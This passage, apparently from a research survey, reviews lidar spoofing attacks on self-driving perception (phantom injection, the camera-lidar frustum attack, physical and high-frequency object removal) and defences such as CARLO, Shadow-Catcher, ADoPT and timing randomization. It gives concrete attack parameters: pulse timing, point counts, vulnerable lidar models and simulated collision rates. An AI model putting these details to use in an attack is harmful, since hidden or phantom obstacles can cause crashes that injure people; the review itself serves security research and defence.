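5. CARLO keeps the box if f is below a fixed threshold and deletes it otherwise.

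The free-space calculation, f, is more reliable than g. When the detector's box is slightly misplaced, points from the road distort g, and its values for real and false cars overlap. In a comparison of KITTI cars with 600 phantoms, the values of f did not overlap even then. But f takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle to compute, compared with 5 for g, so CARLO computes it only in doubtful cases and averages 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle.

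### SVF: teaching the detector about occlusion

Sun and colleagues also redesigned the detector to use the front view, which shows the scene from the lidar's position. A car and the truck hiding it are well apart when seen from above but next to each other in the front view, so a network may be able to connect them. Phantoms also stand out in this view because their points are scattered, while a real car's points form a dense patch.

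Two existing designs, MV3D and MVF, combined the front view with other views, but phantoms fooled them as often as they fooled plain PointPillars. When Sun and colleagues removed the front-view information, accuracy hardly dropped, so the networks had been making little use of it. Their design, sequential view fusion (SVF), forces the detector to use the front view. One network takes only the front view as input and estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. SVF attaches this probability to the point before the point goes to the detector.

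The table compares the two defences on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty. Accuracy is average precision, which combines the share of reported cars that are real with the share of real cars that the detector reports. The "no defence" column gives the accuracy without an attack.

| | No defence | CARLO | SVF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average over all pattern sizes | about 80% | 5.5% | 2.3% |
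| Attack success with the largest patterns | over 95% | under 9.5% | under 4.5% |
| Accuracy of PointPillars | 76.87% | 78.60% | 74.12% |
| Accuracy of PointRCNN | 78.58% | 78.61% | 76.56% |

CARLO raises accuracy slightly because it also deletes some of the detector's own mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a vehicle. About 0.5% of the objects it deleted were real vehicles, all at least 40 m away. SVF stops more phantoms, but it requires retraining and lowers accuracy by about two percentage points.

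Sun and colleagues then tried attacks designed to evade each defence. Against CARLO, they computed patterns that would fool Apollo while making the detected vehicle's box as small as possible, since a smaller box contains less free space. Against SVF, they tried to raise the scores from the front-view network. Neither attack worked. No pattern's average score reached 0.2, while real vehicles averaged 0.73. These were fairly weak tests, though, because the attacker could only rotate a whole pattern or change its distance, which hardly affects the size of the box. An attacker who adjusted each point separately would have far more freedom. Sun and colleagues concede that stronger attacks may break both defences.

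They also argue that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points, no software could distinguish the result from a car by its points, and braking would be the safer choice.

### How CARLO fared in other hands

Later tests were less favourable. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) confirmed that CARLO and SVF stop most phantoms close in front of the car, but found that CARLO did not do so at other positions. CARLO also made a new attack possible, because 200 false points *behind* a real car often caused the defence to reject that car. This attack gets easier with distance because farther cars return fewer points. According to Hau and colleagues' counts, an average car at 20 to 25 m returns 208 points, so another 200 behind it raise g to about one half.

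*Exorcising "Wraith"* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested several defences on three kinds of injection attack. CARLO did best against the attack that Sun and colleagues had designed it for. With a similar loss of accuracy, the best earlier defence removed less than 30% of the false cars, while Xiao and colleagues' own defence removed at least 70% in most cases. Their defence divides a detected car into columns one metre square and uses a trained network to check whether each looks like part of a real object at that distance.

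Any defence that deletes boxes will sometimes delete the box around a real car. Xiao and colleagues consider this tolerable because trackers keep following an object through brief gaps in detection. In one common camera-based system running at 30 frames per second, an object must appear in 6 frames before the tracker follows it, but must be missing from 60 before the tracker drops it. This argument covers occasional errors, but not an attacker who makes the defence reject the same car repeatedly. CARLO also does not protect against attacks that remove genuine points. In their 2022 study of such attacks, Cao and colleagues found that it caused additional missed detections.

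### Shadow-Catcher: looking behind the object

CARLO's tests work poorly on people. In KITTI the average pedestrian returns 206 points and the average cyclist 174, so an attacker limited to 200 points can reproduce either almost completely. A pedestrian's box is also too small to contain much free space. Hau and colleagues moved 60 pedestrians to 6 m ahead and made a copy of each with only 60 points. CARLO's free-space share was zero for most of the pedestrians, both in the originals and in the 60-point copies.

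Their defence, Shadow-Catcher, examines the shadow instead, meaning the region behind an object that the lidar's beams cannot reach. They marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found them behind 597 of 607 objects. To predict a shadow, Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the lidar past the outermost corners of the object's box. The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles:

l = d · h/(H − h)

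Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is its height and H is the height of the lidar. With the lidar 2 m above the road, a car 1.5 m tall whose far side is 8 m away casts a shadow 24 m long.

A real shadow should be empty, but boxes are imprecise and tall objects further back can protrude into it. Shadow-Catcher therefore looks only at the lowest 20 cm above the road and gives each point in the shadow a weight:

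w = 0.5^(a/α) × 0.5^(b/α)

Here a runs from 0 at the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, b runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and α sets how fast the weight falls. Points close behind the object and near the centre line count most, since they are hardest to explain if the object is solid. Shadow-Catcher averages the weights, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and treats any shadow scoring above 0.2 as suspicious.

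Hau and colleagues inserted phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 m ahead, each kind in 200 scenes. Shadow-Catcher detected 94% of the phantoms but wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real objects. If errors were independent, a scene with ten real objects would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.931¹⁰). The test used hand-labelled boxes around the real objects, and a detector's boxes would be less exact. When *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* repeated the experiment with simple phantoms, Shadow-Catcher performed poorly because its estimates of the shadows were noisy.

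The check also gives attackers a reason to put false points in the shadow of a real pedestrian, so that the pedestrian is mistaken for a phantom. Because the score is an average, a single point in the right place can make an empty shadow suspicious. Hau and colleagues therefore added a second check, which looks for clusters. The road behind a phantom produces many dense clusters of points, while a few injected points produce hardly any. In their defence-aware test, an attacker needed at least 200 points to make a typical empty shadow look like a phantom's. They assumed that an attacker could inject at most 200, which left no margin for better equipment.

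Shadow-Catcher's range is about 10 m for a similar reason. The lidar keeps only the strongest echo from each direction, so every false point also removes a genuine one from the region behind it. Further out, where beams are sparse, 200 false points can block enough of them to create a convincing shadow. With more points, an attacker would be able to do this at closer range. In principle, an attacker could also use a removal attack to clear the region behind a phantom.

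### 3D-TC2 and ADoPT: checking the object's past

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) presents 3D-TC2, a defence based on the fact that a real car rarely appears suddenly 6 m ahead. A network uses the previous 20 scans to predict a map of the current scene from above, in which each cell has a label such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. 3D-TC2 then lays the detector's boxes over the map and flags a "vehicle" box as a possible phantom if most cells inside it have some other label.

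On 362 attacked nuScenes scans, 3D-TC2 caught more than 98% of the phantom cars that the detector had accepted. It did much worse with pedestrians, catching 57% with PointPillars and 47% with another detector, SECOND. For cyclists the rates were 95% and 46% respectively, but even the 95% is little evidence that 3D-TC2 can tell phantom cyclists from real ones. The prediction network correctly labelled less than 10% of the cells in the boxes of real cyclists, so 3D-TC2 would have flagged most of them too.

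ADoPT tracks individual points instead of boxes. It estimates how each point moved between scans and uses this to shift the points of the last ten scans to where they should be now. It then combines these older points with the new scan and groups points that lie close together. If a group contains older points, the object was already there in earlier scans, so ADoPT stops treating it as a possible phantom. A group made up only of new points is probably a phantom.

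Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with the older defences on nuScenes. The table gives the percentage of clean scans that each defence flagged by mistake and the percentage of attacked scans that it detected, for phantoms of up to 200 points. The 3D-TC2 figures are for the version that uses PointPillars.

| Defence | False alarms | Phantom cars | Phantom cyclists | Phantom pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
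| CARLO | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| 3D-TC2 | 20.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| ADoPT | 4.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

CARLO flagged clean and attacked scans about equally often, so here it did no better than chance. This may be partly because its thresholds come from KITTI's denser scans. ADoPT detected 85.4% of sparse phantom cars (up to 64 points), with 9.3% false alarms.

ADoPT's lead is clear, but it is not ready for use in a car. At ten scans per second, a false-alarm rate of 4.5% means one false alarm every 2.2 seconds on average. Cho and colleagues also chose different grouping thresholds for dense and sparse phantoms, but a car would have to choose a threshold before knowing which kind to expect. Each check also takes 2.1 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m in that time. Cutting the check to 0.7 seconds made detection worse. 3D-TC2 is much faster, processing about 41 scans per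 second.

ADoPT mostly fails when a phantom touches a real object, because the two form one group and the real part was present in earlier frames. Cho and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. Their argument is weaker for a phantom that extends from a parked car into the lane than for one that stays beside the car.

Phantoms that persist across scans are the larger problem for both defences. Cho et al. and You et al. tested only phantoms that appeared in a single scan, which a tracker might well ignore. A phantom that lasts long enough to be tracked also appears in the record of earlier scans. Cho et al. propose deleting suspicious points at once so that they never enter this record, but this works only if the defence catches the phantom when it first appears. In principle, an attacker could start the phantom far away, where a few points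 are normal, and bring it closer at a plausible speed, but neither team tested this.

CARLO, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT protect only object detection, as Nagata and colleagues point out. Localization would remain vulnerable even if these defences worked perfectly.

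## Attacks that fool a camera and a lidar together

CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and the checks over time all look for signs of forgery in the lidar data alone. A camera provides an independent check, because a laser that injects points into a lidar doesn't make a car appear in the camera image. If the driving software accepts only objects that both sensors detect, it should reject the phantom car. This is the usual argument that sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate, protects against spoofing.

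Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested this argument in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They found that it mostly holds for ordinary phantoms but fails when the false points lie in line with a real car. They studied three kinds of fusion:

- Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet first find a car in the image, then look for it among the lidar points in that direction.
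- AVOD and EPNet compute features from both sensors and combine them before detecting anything.
- Apollo runs separate detectors on the camera and lidar data and merges their results during tracking.

Ordinary phantom objects of up to 200 points generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD. EPNet remained vulnerable, probably because it is prone to false alarms. Nearly 40% of its detections on unattacked KITTI scenes were wrong.

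Another fusion design, the published tracker EagerMOT, did much worse. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated malware that rewrites distances inside the lidar to make a phantom approach from 15 m to 1 m. With lidar alone, the vehicle perceived a nonexistent danger in 97% of KITTI scenes and all nuScenes scenes. Adding a camera through EagerMOT reduced this only to 56% and 36%, respectively. Trackers of this type raise an object's score when a sensor detects it in the expected place and lower the score when a sensor misses it, so consistent lidar detections can outweigh the lack of any camera detection.

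### Why the image agrees with a false distance

A single camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. If a point is X metres to the right of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead, it appears

u = f · X/Z

pixels to the right of the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 720 and a car 1.8 m wide is 20 m ahead. The car is then 720 × 1.8/20 ≈ 65 pixels wide in the image. A point on its rear, 0.6 m to the right of the axis, appears at 720 × 0.6/20 = 21.6 pixels. A false lidar point 30 m ahead and 0.9 m to the right corresponds to 720 × 0.9/30 = 21.6 pixels, exactly the same place.

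The points that project onto the car's box in the image form a frustum, a wedge of space that widens with distance. In this example it is 2.7 m wide at 30 m, so a phantom of normal car size fits inside. At 10 m it is only 0.9 m wide, but detectors also classify parts of cars as cars. To place points at 30 m, the attacker must make pulses reach the lidar 67 nanoseconds after the real car's echoes. The camera image then shows a car in that direction, and the lidar places it 10 m too far away.

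In the frustum attack, the attacker needs to know roughly where the real car is, but not how the detector works. The simplest position for the laser is on the real car or on a taller vehicle in the same lane, where it is already in line.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues demonstrated the injection on a physical VLP-16 lidar. They put the laser behind a car, just high enough to shine over it, and moved a cluster of false points to chosen distances behind the car. They repeated this while the car moved, but the lidar and the laser stayed still. They used recorded or simulated data to test the effect on detectors and driving software.

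### How often the frustum attack works

For each car in the KITTI dataset that a detector found when not under attack, the researchers added between 2 and 200 points, at distances from 10 m in front of the car to 30 m behind it. They ran over 75 million such attacks on three lidar-only detectors and four fusion detectors. A random cluster of points worked about as well as a cluster shaped like a car, so the attacker doesn't need to place each point precisely.

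They called a car "attackable" if at least one combination of point count and distance succeeded. By that measure, they could create a phantom in line with nearly every car 15 to 40 m away, on all seven detectors. For about half of the cars at 35 m, some combination also made the detector miss the real car, except on EPNet. These figures are upper limits, because an attacker at the roadside doesn't know which combination will work and cannot try them all on the same scan.

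Still, against nearly all the detectors, the attack needed fewer than 20 points on average. Distant cars were easier targets. Phantoms very close to the real car failed because the detector merged the two.

Frustum PointNet looks for only one object per box in the image, so a phantom replaces the real car. In one scan, a car 25 m away had 238 lidar points, but 20 false points placed 7 m behind it moved the detection there. The four fusion detectors date from 2018 to 2020. Zhang and colleagues have since included a newer fusion network, LoGoNet, in their benchmark.

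### From false detections to braking

A tracker should reject a car that suddenly jumps by 10 m, so Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues moved the false points gradually. They tested this attack on Frustum PointNet combined with a tracker that discards detections too far from an object's predicted position.

In one case, a real car was waiting across an intersection, 35 m from the victim vehicle. The attack injected 65 points at each of ten successive positions over two seconds, which made the car seem to accelerate towards the victim. The detector and tracker accepted eight of the ten, and the tracker predicted a collision about one second later. In the other, the victim was following a car on a highway at 25 m/s. Five injections of 60 points over one second made the car ahead appear to pull away. An adaptive cruise control might then speed up and close in on the real car, though this test covered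 only the detector and tracker.

They also ran Apollo with a driving simulator. Since they could not change the sensor data live, they recorded a drive, added false points between the victim and the car ahead, ran Apollo on the altered recording and replayed its commands. Apollo braked hard and stopped in its lane. They could not use this method to test false points behind the car ahead.

### Why occlusion defences miss it

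A phantom behind a real car lies in the car's shadow, where the lidar normally records few points, so CARLO finds few beams passing through it. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues tested defences with phantoms 5 to 16 m behind real cars. Of the attacks that had fooled a detector, CARLO missed 92% to 100%, depending on the detector, and SVF missed 90%. Shadow-Catcher missed 58% to 91% of the successful attacks on the fusion detectors and rejected most of the real objects.

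They did not test these defences against phantoms in front of the real car. CARLO might do better there, because the beams that reach the real car would have to pass through the phantom.

LIFE, a defence that compares camera and lidar data, would probably fail for a different reason. It compares them mainly in the camera's two-dimensional view, where the false points are in the right place. The researchers did not test LIFE against the frustum attack, but its developers had reported that it misses false points behind or very near real objects.

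### Choosing which part of a car to hide

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) uses "frustum" differently, to mean a one-degree-wide slice of the lidar scan, and its attack does not involve a camera. The attacker tries to hide a real object by removing or shifting its points in as few slices as possible, because disturbing a wide sector can overheat the laser equipment.

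To find the best slices, the attack measures how much each point contributes to a detection. It moves a car's points in 25 steps from a reference position to their true positions, computes how strongly each point affects the detector's output at each step, and adds up the results. Combining these contributions over thousands of scenes gives one overhead map for all cars. The edges of a car matter most, and the attack starts with the slices that contain the most important areas.

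On nuScenes, the map-guided attack hid 96.6% of cars 5 to 8 m away by attacking 20 slices. Simulated versions of two earlier removal attacks, aimed at the middle of the car, hid 78.3% and 73.5% with the same number of slices. The map-guided attack matched them with only 10 slices, or 15 on KITTI. With three slices, it hid 97% of pedestrians, compared with about 74% for the earlier attacks. Needing fewer slices is most useful for pedestrians, since 20 slices still cover about the full width of a car's rear at 5 m.

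The attacker needs a detector's gradients to compute the map, but may be able to use a different detector from the victim's. With 30 slices, a map computed on PointPillars hid 94.8% of KITTI cars from SECOND, compared with 88.1% for a map computed on SECOND itself.

You and colleagues also tried a defence that looks for shadows with no visible object in front of them. It raised false alarms in 61% of unattacked KITTI scenes, often because it mistook naturally sparse areas for shadows.

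All of these tests used edited recordings and lidar-only detectors. A camera would still record the hidden car, and some evidence suggests that this helps the system keep track of it. When the malware in *What Would Trojans Do?* erased objects from KITTI lidar data, a lidar-only system lost an additional 0.49 tracked objects per frame on average, while EagerMOT, which combines camera and lidar data, lost an additional 0.06.

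### A phantom in both sensors

The frustum attack needs a real car in the camera image to match the false points. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes forging the image as well. An infrared projector would draw a pattern on the road that the camera software wrongly detects as a car or pedestrian, while another device injects matching points into the lidar. The attacker would have to know the sensors' relative positions and deliver both forgeries within the same cycle, about 100 milliseconds for the lidar used in KITTI.

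Khan and Hasan simulated the attack without building this equipment. They pasted pictures into 400 KITTI images and added matching points 20 to 40 m ahead in the lidar scans. The detector reported the phantom in the right place with a confidence above 0.5 in 342 cases, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for vehicles and 83% for pedestrians. Because they edited the images directly, the result depends on the projection working, even in sunlight or on a surface that reflects infrared poorly.

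It is also unclear whether the false images contributed anything. The detector was based on PointPillars, which normally uses only lidar. Khan and Hasan describe a version that attaches image features to the points, but they report no comparison with an attack that uses only false lidar points. Sun and colleagues had already fooled plain PointPillars in over 80% of attempts without attacking a camera. The 85.5% is therefore weak evidence that the attack defeats fusion.

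### What fusion can still do

Fusion makes attacks harder even when it doesn't stop them. A frustum attacker has to keep a laser in line with two vehicles, and Cross-Modal Phantom requires two synchronized forgeries. Miroslav Pajic, whose laboratory at Duke University developed the frustum attack, saw little risk that anyone would go to this trouble to attack ordinary passing cars. In Pratt School of Engineering's *WARNING* (2022), he was more concerned about military vehicles, and about hackers who could add false lidar points through software and attack many vehicles at once.

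The protection that fusion gives also depends on how it weighs the sensors. In *What Would Trojans Do?*, random errors of 100 pixels in the camera's bounding boxes hardly affected EagerMOT's tracking, but errors of half a metre in the lidar's boxes degraded it considerably, so an attack on the lidar alone can do serious harm.

Relying more on the camera also has risks. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacked six fusion detectors with patterned patches in the camera images and left the lidar data unchanged. A patch on the road cut one detector's average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553, but barely affected the other four. A patch on the object itself worked on all six, reducing the average confidence from 0.728 to 0.156.

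A better defence against the frustum attack is a second estimate of distance. Some networks can estimate distance from a single image, using clues such as an object's apparent width. In the example above, the car is 65 pixels wide, so it would have to be 2.7 m wide if it were really 30 m away. *What Would Trojans Do?* tested a design in which the camera and lidar each track objects in three dimensions before the software compares the tracks. It also tested a simpler alarm, which rejects a track if one sensor supports it much more strongly than the other. The table shows the results when the malware moved a real car's points along the line of sight. "False danger" is the share of scenes in which the attack made the vehicle perceive danger that wasn't there, and the last column gives the average increase in missed objects per frame.

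| Design | False danger, KITTI | False danger, nuScenes | Missed objects, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar alone | 65% | 67% | 0.50 |
| EagerMOT fusion | 60% | 57% | 0.28 |
| EagerMOT with disagreement alarm | 35% | 41% | 0.53 |
| Separate 3D tracks from each sensor | 0% | 1% | 0.41 |

Separate tracking almost eliminated false danger, but the vehicle still lost track of real cars. When the sensors disagree, an attacker may have added a false object or removed a real one, and this design discards the object in both cases. It therefore loses much of fusion's protection against removal. When the malware erased objects, the design missed an additional 0.43 objects per frame, compared with 0.06 for EagerMOT. The false-danger columns also don't count cases where the vehicle treats the road as safe while a real car is in the way, so the 0% and 1% make the design look safer than it is.

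Two cameras side by side could measure distance more directly. If they are 50 cm apart and each has a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 20 m away shifts by 720 × 0.5/20 = 18 pixels between the two images, and a car 30 m away by 12. Hallyburton warned in 2022 that no one had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether such cameras agree with a lidar, or what to do if they don't. Covering every direction would also take several pairs of cameras.

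Radar would add a separate measurement of distance and a direct measurement of speed. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) notes that modern radars measure the two independently, so a forged distance can be detected if it changes at a rate that doesn't match the measured speed. But attackers have spoofed radar too, and neither Duke study tested whether radar stops the frustum attack.

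Petit and colleagues' idea of comparing measurements between cars could also help here, since a car in another position may have a clear view of the spot where the phantom appears. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) tested this approach in simulation, assuming that a laser attacker can spoof only one vehicle's lidar at a time.

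## Hiding real objects from older and newer lidars

In 2021, Hau and colleagues proposed the Object Removal Attack, the first to hide objects with timed laser pulses. Like the early phantom attacks, it relied on the ability to create about 200 false points. A bright false echo that appears to come from behind a car's surface replaces the weaker genuine one. If enough of the car's points move back, outside the box a detector would draw around it, the detector may no longer recognize a car. When a car had more than 200 points, the attack moved a random selection of them.

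According to *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025), the attack reduced the share of objects found in the original simulations by up to about 65% with the PointRCNN detector and 70% with Point-GNN. But the displaced points remain in the scan, so the attack's success depends on how the detector interprets them.

### The Physical Removal Attack

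Cao and colleagues avoided this dependence in *You Can't See Me*. Their Physical Removal Attack exploits two filters to delete an object's points before they reach the detector. The attacker sends a bright pulse that arrives almost as soon as the lidar fires, so the lidar registers something less than 40 cm away. The first filter keeps this false echo and drops the weaker one from a real object, such as a pedestrian. The second filter then discards the false point as too close to be reliable, which leaves no points in that direction.

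The attacker has to fire early. With the attacker 5 m away and the false point at 30 cm, the delay formula from the 2017 attack gives

d = 2 × (0.3 m − 5 m)/(3 × 10⁸ m/s) ≈ −31 nanoseconds

The attack pulse must leave 31 nanoseconds before the lidar's own pulse arrives, which is possible only if the lidar fires on a predictable schedule. The attack is easier than drawing a phantom car because the exact distance doesn't matter as long as it is below the cut-off.

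The lidar, its driver software and the driving system each apply a minimum-distance cut-off, and the largest one takes effect. For one Velodyne model, the HDL-64E, the default is 90 cm in Apollo and 2 m in Autoware, an open-source driving system. Setting the software cut-offs to zero would not stop the attack, because users usually cannot change the lidar's internal cut-off. Reporting two echoes per pulse did not help either, as a traffic cone still vanished in a test.

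In a laboratory, with the attacker 2.5 m from a VLP-16, Cao and colleagues could reliably remove all the points in a 45-degree sector, about 3,600 in total. A sector of angle θ is 2d·sin(θ/2) wide at distance d, so a 45-degree sector is 7.7 m wide at 10 m. Outdoors, the attack removed fewer points as the attacker moved further away, and fewer by day than at night. With the attacker 8 m from the lidar, it still hid a pedestrian crossing 4 m in front of a parked car.

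To test detectors, the researchers edited KITTI scans of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles that were easy to detect and 6 to 28 m away. They widened the empty sector one degree at a time. The table gives the angle at which each system stopped detecting the object.

| System | Pedestrians | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo 5.0 | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | 8° | 23° |

Autoware looks more robust partly because its criterion for a successful attack was stricter. Every point of the object had to disappear, whereas for PointPillars and Apollo the confidence score only had to fall below the detection threshold.

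Adding a camera gave little protection. Removing 4 degrees of lidar points reduced pedestrian detection from 73% to 4% with Frustum ConvNet, from 80% to 4% with AVOD and from 63% to 4% with Autoware's fusion. All three need lidar points to place an object in three dimensions. EagerMOT, which lost few objects when malware erased their lidar points, can probably keep following an object with the camera alone.

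Cao and colleagues also simulated Apollo driving towards a stationary car or pedestrian. An empty sector of only 5 degrees made the vehicle speed up when it should have braked. The vehicle could hit the obstacle even if the attack hid it for 40% of the drive. When a hidden obstacle reappears, a vehicle at speed v braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, which is 6.6 m at 32 km/h with braking of 6 m/s². The simulation assumed that every point in the sector vanished, which favours the attacker. In a road trial at about 5 km/h, the attack had a success rate of 92.7% for removing at least 90% of a traffic cone's points, and 83.6% for removing all of them.

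An empty sector is easy to detect, however. A defence that looks for unexplained shadows caught none of the attacks, because it relies on some points remaining in front of each shadow. Cao and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler check, which raises an alarm if a scan has no points across more than one degree. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and correctly classified all 611 attacked and 75 clean scans from their own lidar. On clean KITTI scans, the false-alarm rate was 0.02%, or about one every eight minutes at ten scans per second. The check takes 7.9 milliseconds. It cannot restore the missing points, and it doesn't work against the Object Removal Attack, which leaves no gap.

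### Whole cars made of false points

By 2023, attackers could also inject far more than 200 points. In *PLA-LiDAR* (2023), Jin and colleagues injected about 4,200 in tests on the VLP-16 and a similar lidar from Robosense. *Navigating Threats* describes two ways they chose the points. In the first, they recorded a real object with a lidar of the same model and replayed its points, which requires no knowledge of the detector. In the second, they computed a smaller pattern that either creates a phantom or hides a real object by suppressing the boxes the detector proposes around it.

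Sato and colleagues then injected more than 6,000 points across over 80 degrees of a VLP-16's view. They injected 6,514 points at 10 m in daylight, whereas Cao and colleagues had removed fewer than 1,000 at that distance. Sato and colleagues attributed the difference to a better-focused beam and concluded that distance and daylight matter less than earlier work suggested. They could arrange the injected points into recognizable cars, people and text. Each point was off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans.

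An attacker who can inject 6,000 points can copy all of the roughly 2,000 points that a nearby car would produce, without relying on a weakness in the detector. This also undermines CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher, whose designers assumed that phantoms would be sparse or imprecise.

But Sato and colleagues achieved this control, which they call chosen-pattern injection, only on the VLP-16, the lidar used in nearly all the earlier attacks. Even the design of Velodyne's VLP-32c, which is almost as old, happens to prevent it. The VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, and an attack pulse reaches both receivers, so false points always come in pairs at the same distance.

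### Unpredictable and recognizable pulses

Sato and colleagues examined nine lidars, three older Velodyne models and six newer sensors from 2019 to 2021. Five of the newer sensors use timing randomization, and the sixth, Hesai's XT32, uses pulse fingerprinting.

The more the interval between pulses varies, the further a false point can land from where the attacker wanted it. The Livox Horizon, for example, waits between 4.0 and 4.3 microseconds between pulses. An attacker who aims for the middle of that range can be wrong by up to 150 nanoseconds, which moves the point by 22.5 m. The Robosense Helios varies its timing much less, with a standard deviation of about 5 nanoseconds, or 75 cm.

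The study's tables give 45 m and 1.5 m for these two lidars, exactly twice as much, apparently because the researchers forgot to halve the distance for the round trip. They used the doubled values in their simulations, so the results below may exaggerate the protection, especially for the Helios. However, errors would add up if the attacker had to predict several pulses ahead.

They simulated phantom cars at 15 distances up to 14 m and counted an attack as successful if any detected box overlapped the phantom. The five detectors covered the three main types, which sort points into cells, process them individually or do both. Without randomization, 80% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. Randomization cut the average success rate across the five lidars to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector.

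Training data mattered more than the type of detector. The researchers tested versions of PointPillars trained on five datasets. With timing randomization, phantoms succeeded 10% of the time on Apollo's version and 16% on the one trained on Waymo's data, but 90% on the Lyft version and 100% on the nuScenes version. The last two can recognize a car from as few as ten points, so even a badly scattered phantom may contain enough. The same sensitivity makes a real car harder to hide, and the ranking of the versions was roughly reversed in the removal tests.

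The XT32's fingerprint is different: the lidar sends two pulses for each measurement and apparently accepts an echo only if the two arrive with the right spacing. Hesai doesn't document this, so Sato and colleagues inferred it from the lidar's pulses. When they fired pulses rapidly at the sensor, a few pairs matched by chance, which produced 113 false points.

A random 100 points from a well-shaped phantom car were usually enough to fool a detector, so this level of fingerprinting reduced the success of injection by only 3% on average in the simulations. It protects much better against removal, because a nearby car that loses 100 of its 2,000 points still looks like a car.

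The XT32 can also measure distances down to zero, so the Physical Removal Attack would have no minimum-distance filter to exploit even if the attacker could synchronize with the lidar.

### High-frequency removal

The Physical Removal Attack fails on all the newer lidars that Sato and colleagues measured, because it requires precise timing. They therefore adapted the saturation attack into high-frequency removal (HFR). The attacker fires pulses more frequently than the lidar does, so at least one false pulse arrives during each period when the lidar can detect an echo. If that pulse is stronger than the real echo, the lidar records it instead.

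The attacker doesn't know when the lidar fired, so each point lands at a random distance or outside the range the lidar reports. Scattering the points this way destroys the shape of a real car, though it couldn't create a fake one. Timing randomization cannot prevent the attack because it doesn't depend on predicting when the lidar fires.

The table shows how many points the researchers injected and removed. The last column is the share of points in the affected sector that HFR removed. They injected points with synchronized pulses on the two older lidars and with rapid random pulses on the others.

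| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed by HFR | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | two lasers fire at once | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | timing randomization | 19,182 | about 19,200 | 80% |
| Intel L515 | timing randomization | 321 | about 206,000 | 91% |
| Robosense Helios | timing randomization | 3,203 | 4,108 | 25% |
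| Ouster OS1-32 | timing randomization, unusual wavelength | 28 | 28 | 44% |
| Hesai XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2% |

Two of the low figures are misleading. The Helios has a very tall field of view, and the attack beam covered only part of it. In the middle, where cars and pedestrians appear, HFR worked about as well as on other lidars. The Ouster sensor uses light at 865 nanometres, for which the researchers could not buy a strong enough laser. Its result is therefore not evidence about timing randomization, and the protection would disappear if such lasers became common. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength, but has no filter to block other light. It reaches only 9 m, so its result is less relevant to cars.

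The researchers tested another kind of weakness on the Leddar Pixell, which lights up a wide area with each flash. A simple relay made a whole row of its measurements appear far away, whereas a relay affects only a narrow angle on a scanning lidar.

Outdoors, HFR hid five real cars from Apollo's PointPillars detector for 100 consecutive scans, or just over 10 seconds. In detector simulations, timing randomization as strong as the Helios's lowered the success rate by 35% on average compared with the VLP-16, and the XT32's fingerprinting lowered it by 63%. A car counted as hidden only if no detected box touched it, a much stricter test than requiring an overlap below 0.7.

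They then simulated Apollo driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary car, with the attack starting at various distances. The table gives the number of collisions in ten runs.

| Attack and lidar | 10 m | 15 m | 17 m | 18 to 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Removal Attack, VLP-16 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| HFR, VLP-16 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| HFR, VLP-32c | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| HFR, Helios | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
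| HFR, XT32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack that began at 10 m was usually too late, probably because Apollo had already stopped or nearly stopped. Cao and colleagues had noticed that it normally stops more than 10 m before an obstacle. With the Helios, timing randomization made the detector miss the car less often, but the vehicle still crashed in every run when the attack started early enough. In one run the car reappeared before the collision, but too briefly to prevent it. With the XT32, HFR still hid the car from some detectors in up to 32% of cases but never caused a crash, probably because the tracker kept track of the car when the detector missed it.

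Sato and colleagues nevertheless recommended timing randomization for all lidars, since it costs almost nothing and greatly hinders injection. They reported their findings to seven lidar suppliers and three self-driving companies, and five of the ten were investigating when they presented the work in 2024. They could not test lidars that companies such as Waymo build for their own cars.

### Making fingerprints harder to match

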